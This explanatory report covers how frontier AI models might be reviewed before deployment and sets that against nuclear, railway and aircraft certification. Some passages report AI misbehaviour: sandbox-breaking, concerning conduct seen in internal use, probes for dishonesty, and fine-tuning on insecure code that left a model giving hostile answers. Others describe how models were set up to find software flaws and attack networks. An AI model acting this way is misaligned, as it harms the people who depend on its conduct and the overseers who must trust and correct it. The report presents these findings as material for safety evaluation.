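# Reviewing the General Design of a Frontier AI Model Before It Is Deployed

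## What it means to review an AI model's design in general

A general review of an artificial intelligence (AI) model assesses the model or its design without specifying who will later use it or for what. The models considered here are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. They can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for governing such models, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed that many existing and proposed rules focus instead on how AI is used in risky settings such as law enforcement. They argued that such rules would probably miss some of the most severe risks, because people outside any regulated sector can also use a general-purpose model's dangerous abilities.

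In some industries, experts review a design before anyone decides where to use it. British regulators, for example, assess a reactor design before anyone licenses a site for it. Can regulators or outside reviewers judge a frontier model once, in the same way?

Parts of this practice already exist. In November 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two other outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release. How much such testing can settle depends partly on what "design" means, and the word has several possible meanings for AI.

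### From architecture to deployment

A neural network's architecture consists of its layers, their connections and the steps by which it processes text. This structure can do nothing useful until it is trained. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 61 layers, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The network receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, one component relates a token to the text before it, and another passes the token through six small sub-networks, known as experts, which a routing rule picks from the layer's 384.

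A training recipe is the data, computing power and sequence of training stages that turn an architecture into a working model. DeepSeek's recipe for V4-Pro started with 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, in passages that grew during training from about 4,000 tokens to a million. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, and finally taught a single model to imitate them.

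Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to any input. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion of them, and anyone can download them. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) notes that developers who publish weights mostly withhold their training data and full training recipe, or document them only in part. An outside reviewer with only the weights can run the model but cannot check what data it was trained on or how.

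A model consists of an architecture and one particular set of weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for a reason explained below.

A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple scaffold they built around an earlier Anthropic model. They put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment, let the model read and run the code, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a security flaw. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and interesting. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings.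 Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with her tools. Better tools can increase what a model achieves even if its weights stay the same.

A system is a model together with its instructions, tools, filters, monitoring and access rules. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, but they are different systems. Fable 5 is open to the public and has filters that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 runs without the relevant filters, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it. On tests of skills such as writing attack code, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. What the same weights can do in this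 field therefore depends on the system around them. A system's rules can also cover how data is handled. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current public version, says that by default the company retains users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

Deployment means making a system available to particular users or for particular tasks. It can happen inside the company that developed the system, well before any public launch. Anthropic reported that it used Mythos Preview, the model in the OpenBSD work, heavily for coding and generating data while only certain customers outside the company had access.

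### The plan, the trained model and the system in its setting

Reviewing a design can mean reading a plan before training starts. There is no model to test yet, so the reviewer works from documents that cover the architecture, the size of the planned training run, the data, the intended safeguards (measures that stop a model's abilities from causing harm) and results from the developer's earlier models, from which to extrapolate. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues counted risk assessment before training among practices that still needed development. Even the developers have limited foresight at this point, and an outsider with the same plan could hardly have more. While training V4, DeepSeek's engineers met repeated instability, with sudden jumps in the model's error. They found two remedies that worked, but *DeepSeek-V4* leaves open why they work.

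A review can also examine a trained model before release, when reviewers can run experiments and a developer may publish many of them. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. It covers help with chemical and biological weapons, attacks on software, attempts to break the safeguards, simulated situations that probe for dishonesty, and internal measurements of whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. Outside bodies add their own results. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview access to vulnerable networks under controlled conditions, instructed it to attack, and saw it carry out multi-stage attacks. This is good evidence of what the model can do when instructed, but much weaker evidence of what it would do unprompted in an ordinary office network over several weeks.

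Evidence of that last kind comes from a system in its setting, and includes logs of real use, incident reports, users' habits and the other software the system touches. Some of it is very hard to get before the system is in use. Before Anthropic let Mythos Preview act more widely as an agent on its internal systems, it ran a new 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning how far its conduct matches what its developer intends. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that, by Anthropic's own account, the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, so they are a poor guide to the final model. They are better evidence about the review, because ordinary work brought out behaviour that a day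 of testing had not.

A general review examines a plan or a trained model, while a deployment-specific evaluation examines a system in the setting where it is or will be used. The boundary is not sharp, because a context of use can be very wide, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. For frontier models it usually includes a large public, free to ask for almost anything. A general review therefore still rests on assumptions about use, and some researchers doubt that safety is a property of a model apart from those assumptions.

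### Reviews, certificates and licences

A review ends in an opinion. Certification is narrower. It is a finding that something meets a stated standard, which someone has to write first. A licence is permission, and it is meaningful only if the authority that grants it can also refuse it.

METR's work on Mythos 5 was a review, not a certification or a licence. Its results were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research, and Anthropic cited them as support. Anderljung and colleagues treated certification and licensing separately, as stronger instruments. They thought voluntary certification would help but would probably fall short without government intervention, and they discussed licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them.

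Buhl and colleagues distinguish the roles people play as well as the instruments. A developer argues that its system is safe enough, a reviewer examines that argument, and a decision-maker acts on the result. One regulator may hold the last two roles. In nuclear power and on the railways, the regulator must approve the operator's safety argument before granting a licence, and approval and licensing remain separate acts even when the same office performs both.

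### What a safety case contains

In many hazardous industries, the developer gives the reviewer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so the burden of proof is on the developer. A safety case has to explain why the test results are enough, so the results alone do not qualify, and neither does a list of good practices.

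Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch what each might look like for a frontier model.

- The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, the model has a trillion parameters (another word for weights), anyone with a free online account can reach it, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer allows for a year of improvements in scaffolds and prompting, and for some further training. Beyond those margins it must write a new safety case. A scope can also exclude uses, such as medical diagnosis, though the developer may then have to show how it will prevent them.
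- The objectives say what "safe enough" means. The sketch treats a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least one in ten million per year.
- The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. The sketch uses an inability argument: the model cannot cause serious harm even if it tries, because it stays below a series of capability limits.
- The evidence consists of test reports, findings from outside experts who tried to provoke harmful behaviour, consultations on where the limits should lie, and forecasts of later improvements.

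The weak step in this example is from the evidence to the objective, because no practical number of tests can directly measure a chance of one in ten million per year. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use looser objectives or stand-ins such as capability limits, and they do not claim that their sketch would be sound even for near-term systems. Critics in other industries say the method can give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence on whether it works, although most practitioners think it does.

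Inability arguments suit a general review well. If a model cannot do something even with good tools and determined testers, it probably cannot do it in a hospital or a bank either. But these arguments are becoming harder to make. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having dangerous capabilities related to known chemical and biological weapons, so its case for releasing Fable 5 to the public relies on filters, which are part of the system rather than the weights. Buhl and colleagues foresaw such a shift. Once a model passes the capability limits, a developer has to argue that outside controls contain it or that the model itself is trustworthy, and in 2024 neither argument had well-established methods. Only the trustworthiness argument would still be about the model itself, since an argument from controls holds only where the controls are in place.

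### Abilities that come to light after training

A deeper difficulty affects all four parts of a safety case. An engineer specifies what a reactor will do before building it. A reviewer can use the specification to work out how each component might fail, then check the finished plant against that analysis. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe this as the logic of classical safety cases and argue that it does not hold for AI. Developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next token, and its capabilities are "discovered after training rather than defined before it".

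Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with a later model, Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks. Carlini and colleagues write that they had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for this, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Other abilities are discovered only after release. For instance, users found that language models solve problems better when a prompt tells them to reason step by step.

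The contrast with older engineering has limits. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual drift in how people run a plant. AI training is also partly predictable. Anderljung and colleagues note that overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, while particular abilities can jump, though researchers dispute how real the jumps are. A reviewer who had known in advance that Mythos Preview would be better at coding could have guessed that it would also be better at attacking software, but the increase from two successes to 181 would have been much harder to foresee.

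There is no full specification of a frontier model's behaviour to check the model against, so a reviewer must first find out what the model does and then judge whether that is acceptable. There is also no obvious point at which to stop looking, because nobody can test every task that a general-purpose model might perform.

### Model M

Suppose a frontier model, Model M, has one architecture, one training recipe and one final set of weights, and people can get it in four ways. The public can use a chat app, which has filters and bans accounts that misuse it. Companies can buy a coding agent that works on their computers for hours with little supervision. Hospitals can buy a triage tool that ranks arriving patients by urgency. Anyone can also download the weights, run them on their own machines without any filters, and train them further. If a tester finds that Model M can write working attack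 code, the finding matters to some degree for all four. If the tester finds that the chat app's filters block requests for such code, that is reassuring about the chat app but irrelevant to the downloaded weights.

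## How reactors, railway equipment and aircraft are approved by design

Manufacturers of reactors, railway signals and airliners also sell one design to customers who use it in different places. Their regulators have decades of practice deciding which questions they can settle once for the design and which they must ask again for each site, line or airline.

### Generic Design Assessment in Britain

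In Great Britain a company needs a nuclear site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) before it can install or operate a reactor. Generic Design Assessment (GDA) usually happens before licensing. During GDA, ONR assesses the safety and security of a reactor design without reference to a particular site, and the Environment Agency assesses the design's effects on the environment, including radioactive waste.

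The scheme grew out of a government energy review in 2006, and the regulators took on the first four designs in 2007. A main purpose, according to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), is to reach designers early, when they can still change the plans instead of a half-built plant. In 2009, for instance, British regulators objected to the EPR, a large reactor from the French companies EDF and AREVA, because its computerised control and protection systems were not independent enough of each other. The designers added a backup that uses no computers, years before anyone poured concrete for a British EPR.

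The applicant, or "requesting party", is normally the company that sells the reactor. It applies to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), not to the regulators. Under DESNZ's *Entry to Generic Design Assessment for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2022), which covers small and advanced reactors, the applicant submits its plans for schedule, staff, money and security, and an overview of the technology of at most ten pages. DESNZ expects to take three or four months to decide. If it is satisfied, a minister asks the regulators to begin the assessment, but they alone decide whether to do so and whether to continue. The applicant pays ONR's costs, which are much lower than its own.

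A full assessment has three steps. In Step 1, which takes about 12 months, the regulators and the applicant agree which systems and topics the assessment will cover, at which step it will stop, and what kind of document it should produce. The applicant also compares its paperwork with British expectations and proposes how to close any gaps. Foreign designs usually have some, because British regulation mostly sets the goal of keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable, while other countries may prescribe detailed rules.

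Step 2 also takes about 12 months. ONR looks for "showstoppers", meaning fundamental problems that could rule out the design in Britain, before either side spends two years on the details. An applicant can stop after this step, as the American company Holtec did with its SMR-300 reactor in March 2026. In *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec SMR-300*, the Environment Agency agreed that Holtec was applying the relevant law and good practice, but made its conclusions subject to a detailed assessment that nobody had yet requested.

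In Step 3, which takes about 24 months, ONR assesses a sample of the applicant's documents in detail. A full review covers 22 technical topics, including reactor fuel, earthquakes and other external hazards, human factors and decommissioning. In each topic, ONR's specialists choose what to examine, judge it against standards, and trace safety claims through the arguments to the evidence. The sample grows as the assessment goes on. Sampling justifies confidence in the unread documents only if the applicant prepared them as carefully as the ones ONR read. ONR therefore also examines the qualifications of the people who write the safety case, the checks on their work and the procedure for approving it.

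A completed Step 3 has four possible results.

- A Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC) means that ONR is confident that a company could build and operate the design safely and securely on a suitable site.
- An interim DAC means that ONR is largely satisfied but has found significant problems, called GDA issues, for which the applicant has a credible plan. Someone must resolve them before ONR will consider permission for safety-related construction.
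- ONR can refuse a DAC because of an unacceptable shortfall, in which case it publishes its conclusions and the applicant decides whether to do more work.
- A GDA statement records ONR's findings where the agreed scope was too narrow for a DAC.

The Environment Agency issues its own counterpart to the DAC, a Statement of Design Acceptability.

### Planned and actual timetables

The indicative times add up to four years. When it published its 2024 guidance, ONR had completed the process for four designs, and only one of them has gone into construction in Britain.

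| Design | Assessment | Later history in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| EPR (EDF and AREVA) | 2007–2012 | Under construction at Hinkley Point C |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 2007–2017, with a pause of several years | No construction |
| UK ABWR (Hitachi-GE) | 2013–2017 | No construction |
| UK HPR1000 (CGN, EDF and GNI) | 2017–2022 | No construction |

Westinghouse paused the AP1000's assessment for a commercial reason. The EPR and the AP1000 both received interim acceptance in December 2011. EDF and AREVA resolved the EPR's 31 remaining issues within a year. Westinghouse had 51 issues left and no British customer, so it stopped work and did not finish until 2017.

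The regulators are now assessing a 470-megawatt reactor from Rolls-Royce SMR, a British company that intends to build most of the plant as modules in factories. They began on 3 April 2022 and planned to take at most 57 months, finishing the last step in December 2026, according to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR*. The assessment is now behind schedule. The design was still in Step 3 in July 2026, and a public consultation will not open until February 2027, according to the Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026). Rolls-Royce SMR (2026) has told the regulators that it plans to submit the final version of its safety, security and environmental case in March 2027. The regulators must then assess it, so the whole process will take at least five years.

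The review is difficult partly because the design is still changing. ONR's *Cyber security assessment submissions* explains that the company made a significant change to the control and instrumentation system during Step 3, so the design was not mature enough for the company to complete its cyber risk assessments of those systems within the step. ONR had judged the company's method for assessing cyber risk adequate in Step 2, but the company has since changed the method so much that it has to demonstrate it again. In March 2026 the regulators also raised a formal observation about the environmental side, because the company had presented some arguments as complete while the work behind them was still going on, according to the Environment Agency's *Demonstration of Best Available Techniques (BAT) for the Rolls-Royce SMR design* (2026).

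In April 2026 a state-owned company, Great British Energy – Nuclear, nevertheless signed a contract with Rolls-Royce SMR for Britain's first small modular reactors, on the Welsh island of Anglesey.

The regulators want to assess designs faster. ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* sets a target of two years, excluding Step 1, compared with the 36 months now indicated for Steps 2 and 3. To reach it, the regulators are tightening the entry requirements for both steps, because they work most efficiently when a design is stable and the documents are complete at the start. They also plan to publish a single set of joint guidance by spring 2027. The changes are part of a wider programme that followed a government taskforce's 47 recommendations. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ministers expect to complete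 the reforms by the end of 2027. Even two years is much longer than the months between versions of a frontier model.

### What a design acceptance leaves open

A DAC does not permit anyone to build a reactor. It has no binding legal status, and a company can apply for a site licence with a design that has never been through GDA. ONR acknowledges that some companies now do this. A site licence does not by itself permit construction either. ONR can impose legally binding hold points, and the licence holder must wait for ONR to release one before starting any construction that matters for nuclear safety. The company also needs separate environmental permits and planning consent.

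The applicant benefits from less uncertainty and less repetition. At the site stage, ONR does not reassess what it has already assessed unless a design change affects the original findings. A DAC lasts ten years, but ONR can reconsider it sooner if important new information emerges.

The confirmation applies only to sites within a "generic site envelope", a set of values the applicant assumes for matters such as earthquakes, extreme weather and the size of the nearby population. ONR prefers values severe enough to cover many possible sites. An applicant may instead use the characteristics of one real site, but ONR then has to reassess whether its conclusions hold for any other site.

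Some questions can't be answered until there is a site, an operator or an equipment supplier. ONR records the more important ones as assessment findings, which the eventual licence holder must resolve during detailed design, purchasing, construction or testing. A finding might depend on local conditions, how the operator organises its staff, or a test that can't be run until part of the plant is built. Unlike a GDA issue, a finding means that ONR considers the general case sufficient but wants more evidence later.

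The applicant must also track every assumption in its safety case about operating rules, maintenance and emergency arrangements, and have a way to pass them on to the future operator. The Environment Agency similarly required Rolls-Royce SMR to state any conditions on how the plant is run that its environmental argument relies on, and to identify the commitments that future operators will have to honour.

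### Designs that are too incomplete to assess

ONR declines some requests because it could not carry out a "meaningful" assessment. Under its guidance, ONR might assess one complete reactor module from a plant with several, but it would not grant a DAC without also examining how the modules affect each other. It might also take an early concept for a whole plant through Steps 1 and 2, provided the concept includes every significant aspect of safety and security.

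ONR would decline to assess a partial plant whose safety relies on supporting systems outside the agreed scope, because it would need to examine those systems to reach a reasoned judgement. It would also decline to assess a single safety system, such as the control and instrumentation, however distinctive the technology. ONR lacks the context for a balanced assessment without the rest of the plant, and it does not qualify individual components for use in a range of applications. It also has reason to be cautious about immature designs. If too much of a design is unsettled, ONR risks becoming part of the applicant's design process and could end up judging its own suggestions.

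This reasoning poses a problem for reviewing an AI model, because its weights can go into many systems with different protections. By ONR's standard, the weights are closer to a control system than to a plant. Reviewers could still measure what the model can do, but they would have a weak basis for judging any one of those systems safe.

### Binding certification in the United States

American reactor certification has much more legal force than a DAC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which created the scheme in 1989, certifies a design by writing it into federal regulations after notifying the public and inviting comments. When a company later applies to build that design at a site, the NRC treats the matters settled by the certification as resolved, and opponents ordinarily cannot reopen them at the licensing hearing.

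The 1989 rules also limited the NRC's power to impose new requirements on a certified design. While the certification was in force, originally for 15 years, the NRC could do so only by making another regulation, and only to bring the design into line with the rules that applied when it was certified or to ensure adequate protection of the public. The NRC later added other grounds, such as correcting material errors.

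Because certification is final in this way, it is important to state what a certificate leaves out. In January 2023 the NRC certified a small reactor from the American company NuScale but excluded three matters, including whether the steam generator tubes would stay intact during certain oscillations in the flow of water. A company that wanted to build the reactor would have had to settle them in its own licence application. By the time of the certification, NuScale had already applied for approval of a more powerful version, which it obtained in 2025. Certified designs also come with a list of inspections, tests and analyses, and a licence holder must show that the finished plant meets the stated criteria before loading fuel.

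Legal finality gives investors certainty, but it makes it harder to act on evidence that emerges later. That would be a serious drawback for frontier models, because people keep discovering new capabilities in them after release. ONR's arrangement suits them better, because an opinion lapses after ten years and new information can reopen it at any time.

### Railway signalling and its chain of safety cases

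EN 50129 is the European standard for safety-related electronic systems in railway signalling. It divides the safety argument into three levels, which suits an industry where many railways use the same equipment.

- A generic product safety case covers a piece of equipment regardless of where anyone will use it.
- A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as a standard way of combining equipment to control junctions.
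- A specific application safety case covers one installation at one place, including both its design and its physical construction.

An axle counter shows how the levels fit together. It counts the wheels that enter and leave a stretch of track, so that the signalling system can detect whether a train is there. The manufacturer can argue once, for all customers, that the counter very rarely reports an occupied track as clear. At the standard's most demanding level, the rate of dangerous failures must be below one per 100 million hours. But the argument depends on assumptions about how the counter is installed and maintained. The counter may need to stay within a certain temperature range and at a minimum distance from sources of electrical interference, and someone may have to inspect it at set intervals.

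EN 50129 calls such requirements safety-related application conditions. Whoever writes the next safety case must take each condition from the safety cases it relies on and either show that the new design meets it or pass it on. For example, a standard junction layout might meet the condition on distance from interference by fixing where the cables run, but it could not meet the condition on inspection, which would pass to the team responsible for a particular station. Any condition still unmet at the end becomes an instruction to the people who operate and maintain the railway.

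Generic cases save a great deal of repeated work because one railway can reuse a case that assessors have already examined for another. But under Irish rail guidance, only the specific application safety case can support an authorisation. This makes sense because a generic case can be sound and still fail to protect passengers on a line where nobody has met its conditions.

In principle, the same chain would work for the hospital triage tool built on Model M. The developer's findings about the model would carry conditions, the company that builds the tool would meet some of them, and each hospital would have to deal with the rest. But AI developers mostly lack the railway engineers' advantage of a component that behaves predictably enough for its maker to list every condition.

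### Aircraft type certification

An airline relies on several approvals when it flies passengers in a new model of aircraft. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the manufacturer, an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft and an operating certificate for each airline. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing airliner in flight because four bolts were missing. The approved design included the bolts, so the error was in manufacturing, and further study of the design would not have prevented the accident.

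Early in the process, the manufacturer and the FAA settle the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. It normally consists of the rules in force on the date of application. For a large airliner, these rules stay fixed for five years, and a manufacturer that takes longer generally has to meet newer ones. The FAA can grant exemptions or accept a different solution that is equally safe. The manufacturer then shows that the design meets each requirement through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. Some proposals for regulating frontier AI would copy this arrangement.

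When an aircraft design has a feature so new that no adequate rule exists, the FAA writes a special condition. It wrote one in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that a short circuit inside one battery cell would not spread to neighbouring cells. In January 2013 one battery caught fire on a parked aircraft and another failed in flight, and the FAA grounded the American fleet. The agreed basis had given Boeing and the FAA clear requirements, but the requirements for the batteries depended on a poor understanding of how batteries of this kind could fail. Most of what a frontier model does would also be new enough to need special conditions.

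### The Boeing 737 MAX

Manufacturers often modify an existing airliner instead of designing a new one. They can then ask the FAA to amend the existing type certificate, and the review concentrates on what has changed. Areas the change does not affect can stay under the older rules. The manufacturer can also avoid some newer rules if it shows that meeting them would be impractical or would add little safety. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and in March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the same certificate. Boeing wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX with little extra training, which made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt.

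The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward that tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on each movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

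Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The pilots' manual did not explain MCAS. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two airliners, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

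The FAA had reviewed the aircraft over five years. In October 2019 an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and that the documents it received never described the software as one complete function. This gap was easier to miss because the FAA reviewed the aircraft as a series of changes to an older design. The danger came from how those changes worked together and from what pilots already believed about the 737. The panel recommended that the FAA assess every change as part of the whole aircraft.

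The FAA's reviewers also depended on Boeing for information. The agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS.

Regulators grounded the MAX in the United States for 20 months. In the version that returned to service, MCAS compares two sensors and switches off if they disagree, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower the pilots' controls. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator. Congress also changed the approval process in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must validate the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval of critical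 systems.

The Act also set a deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner whose crew alerts did not fully meet modern standards. The 737's alerts fell short of those standards, and in 2022 Congress lifted the deadline, with conditions, for two further versions of the MAX that had not yet been approved.

### Five parts that the schemes share

The schemes differ in legal force and in how much they leave to the operator, but they rest on the same five parts.

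- A reference design is the exact, frozen version to which a review's findings apply. In a GDA it is a list of the documents that define the plant, fixed at an agreed date, and the safety case has to match it exactly. Rolls-Royce SMR's difficulties show how much depends on the freeze: regulators had to reopen work that they had already accepted.
- An operating envelope is the range of conditions of use that a review assumes. For a reactor it includes earthquakes and weather, for an axle counter temperature and interference, and for an aircraft speed and weight. Engineers can measure all of these. The envelope of the 737 MAX also included the reactions of startled pilots, which are much harder to measure, and that was where it failed.
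- The applicant supplies an argument, and the reviewer checks a sample of the evidence for it. No regulator has the staff to repeat all of a manufacturer's analysis. The method works if the reviewer chooses the sample and the applicant is honest about the rest.
- An application condition is a requirement that a general review passes on to whoever later deploys the design. Assessment findings and the conditions in a railway safety case are examples. A condition protects nobody unless it reaches the people who have to act on it. The MAX was safe only if its pilots responded correctly to MCAS, and most of them had never heard of it.
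- Change control is the procedure for deciding which changes a review still covers and which need a new assessment. ONR expects applicants to sort proposed changes by their possible effect on safety and to alert it to the significant ones. The sorting is the difficult step, because someone has to judge the importance of a change before anyone has assessed it fully. Boeing's extension of MCAS to lower speeds looked modest to the people who approved it.

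## Fixing which version of a model is under review

A reference design is harder to specify for a frontier model than for a reactor, because a product's name doesn't reliably show which model people are using. A developer can sell one set of weights under two names, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or replace the weights behind a product without renaming it. A useful record would let someone check a year later whether the system they are using is the one the reviewers examined.

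### What a reference design should record

The record needs at least six entries. They support different conclusions, so a change to one of them need not undo the whole review.

| Entry | What to record | What lapses when it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, connections, maximum length of text | Nearly everything, because a new architecture usually needs newly trained weights |
| Training recipe | Data sources, computing power, order of the stages | Claims about what the model learned from, such as the removal of dangerous biology texts |
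| Weights | A fingerprint of the exact file | Test results on abilities, behaviour and trained refusals |
| Default instructions | The full text that the developer places before a user's first message | Results on how the product behaves by default |
| Safeguards | Filters and their settings, monitoring, rules on who gets access | Claims that the developer would block or notice misuse |
| Tools and scaffold | The software, tools and computing power per answer that testers used | Claims that the model cannot do something |

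If reviewers saw Model M write working attack code, a better scaffold will not make that finding false. But a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with the tools and time they gave it. Inability arguments depend on such negative findings, so they need the most detailed record of how the testers worked.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Identical files always give the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a different one. A hospital that downloads Model M can therefore confirm it has the reviewed version. But a hash can't show whether a difference matters. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run. This changes the hash completely but may barely affect the model's answers.

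Checking a model's identity is harder when the model stays on the developer's servers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a documentation form for developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. As evidence of a model's identity, a developer can enter a hash if it distributes the files, or the service's web address if it does not. But the address can stay the same when the developer changes the model. An outside reviewer would need stronger evidence, such as watching the developer calculate the hash.

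The form also covers any earlier model the new one is based on, the architecture (recommended length 20 words), the main stages of training (400 words) and the reasons for key choices. Twenty words are enough to name a type of architecture but would rarely be enough to show a change to it. Developers must keep old versions of the completed form until ten years after the model goes on the market.

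*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out further duties for the most capable models in a separate chapter on safety and security. The developer must give the EU's AI Office the default instructions, a description of each version on the market and its safeguards, and an account of how testers elicited the model's abilities. On request, it must also supply detailed descriptions of the architecture and of how the model fits into larger systems, as far as it knows. A developer that follows both chapters has most of the material for a reference design, although it is spread over several documents.

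The safety chapter also defines "model", which Google DeepMind left undefined in one of its safety cases. For risk assessment, the word covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the least protected and the most widely used. The word means a single version when a developer compares two models. The wide definition suits risk assessment because an attacker will look for the version with the weakest protection.

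### How much each kind of change can matter

Further training can change a model greatly with little extra computing power. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment on a model that had completed only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Engineers then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. This took about 4% as many processor hours as pre-training. The same training would improve a finished product less, because its developer has already trained it in this way, but the experiment shows that the amount of extra computing power is a weak guide to how much a model will change.

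Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised set of examples, and many developers sell it to customers as a service. It can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the examples. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were hostile or harmful, including some that recommended enslaving humanity, while the original model gave almost no such answers. The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same code but the user in them had asked for insecure code for a class. A reviewer who read only the code could not have told the harmful set of examples from the harmless one.

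This is awkward for rules based on computing power. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples uses a tiny fraction of that. The threshold is a reasonable way to avoid burdening thousands of small companies, but it cannot show whether earlier safety findings still hold. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has explored a more direct method, in which reviewers measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour and use the result to help decide whether the model is new.

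Developers can also test likely modifications in advance. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk. A review with such evidence can cover some later fine-tuning, provided that outsiders don't find much better methods than the developer's staff.

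A scaffold can greatly improve a model's performance without changing its weights. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a visual puzzle test called ARC-AGI-2, verified a result from the start-up Poetiq. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the puzzles by itself and 54% inside Poetiq's scaffold, which had the model repeatedly criticise and revise its answers. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31, so part of the gain came from extra computing power.

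More computing power per answer can improve results even with almost no scaffold. When DeepSeek's engineers had their experimental model answer each mathematics problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 71% to 86.7%. A customer can do the same by asking a question repeatedly, so a review that tested only one attempt per problem would understate what users can get from the model.

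Removing a filter doesn't change the model's abilities, but it gives the user access to the ones the filter blocked. The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on tests of hacking skill shows that this effect can be large. This is the easiest of the five changes to review in advance, because testers can switch the filters off and measure what the model can do.

### Reusing an assessment for a "similarly safe or safer" model

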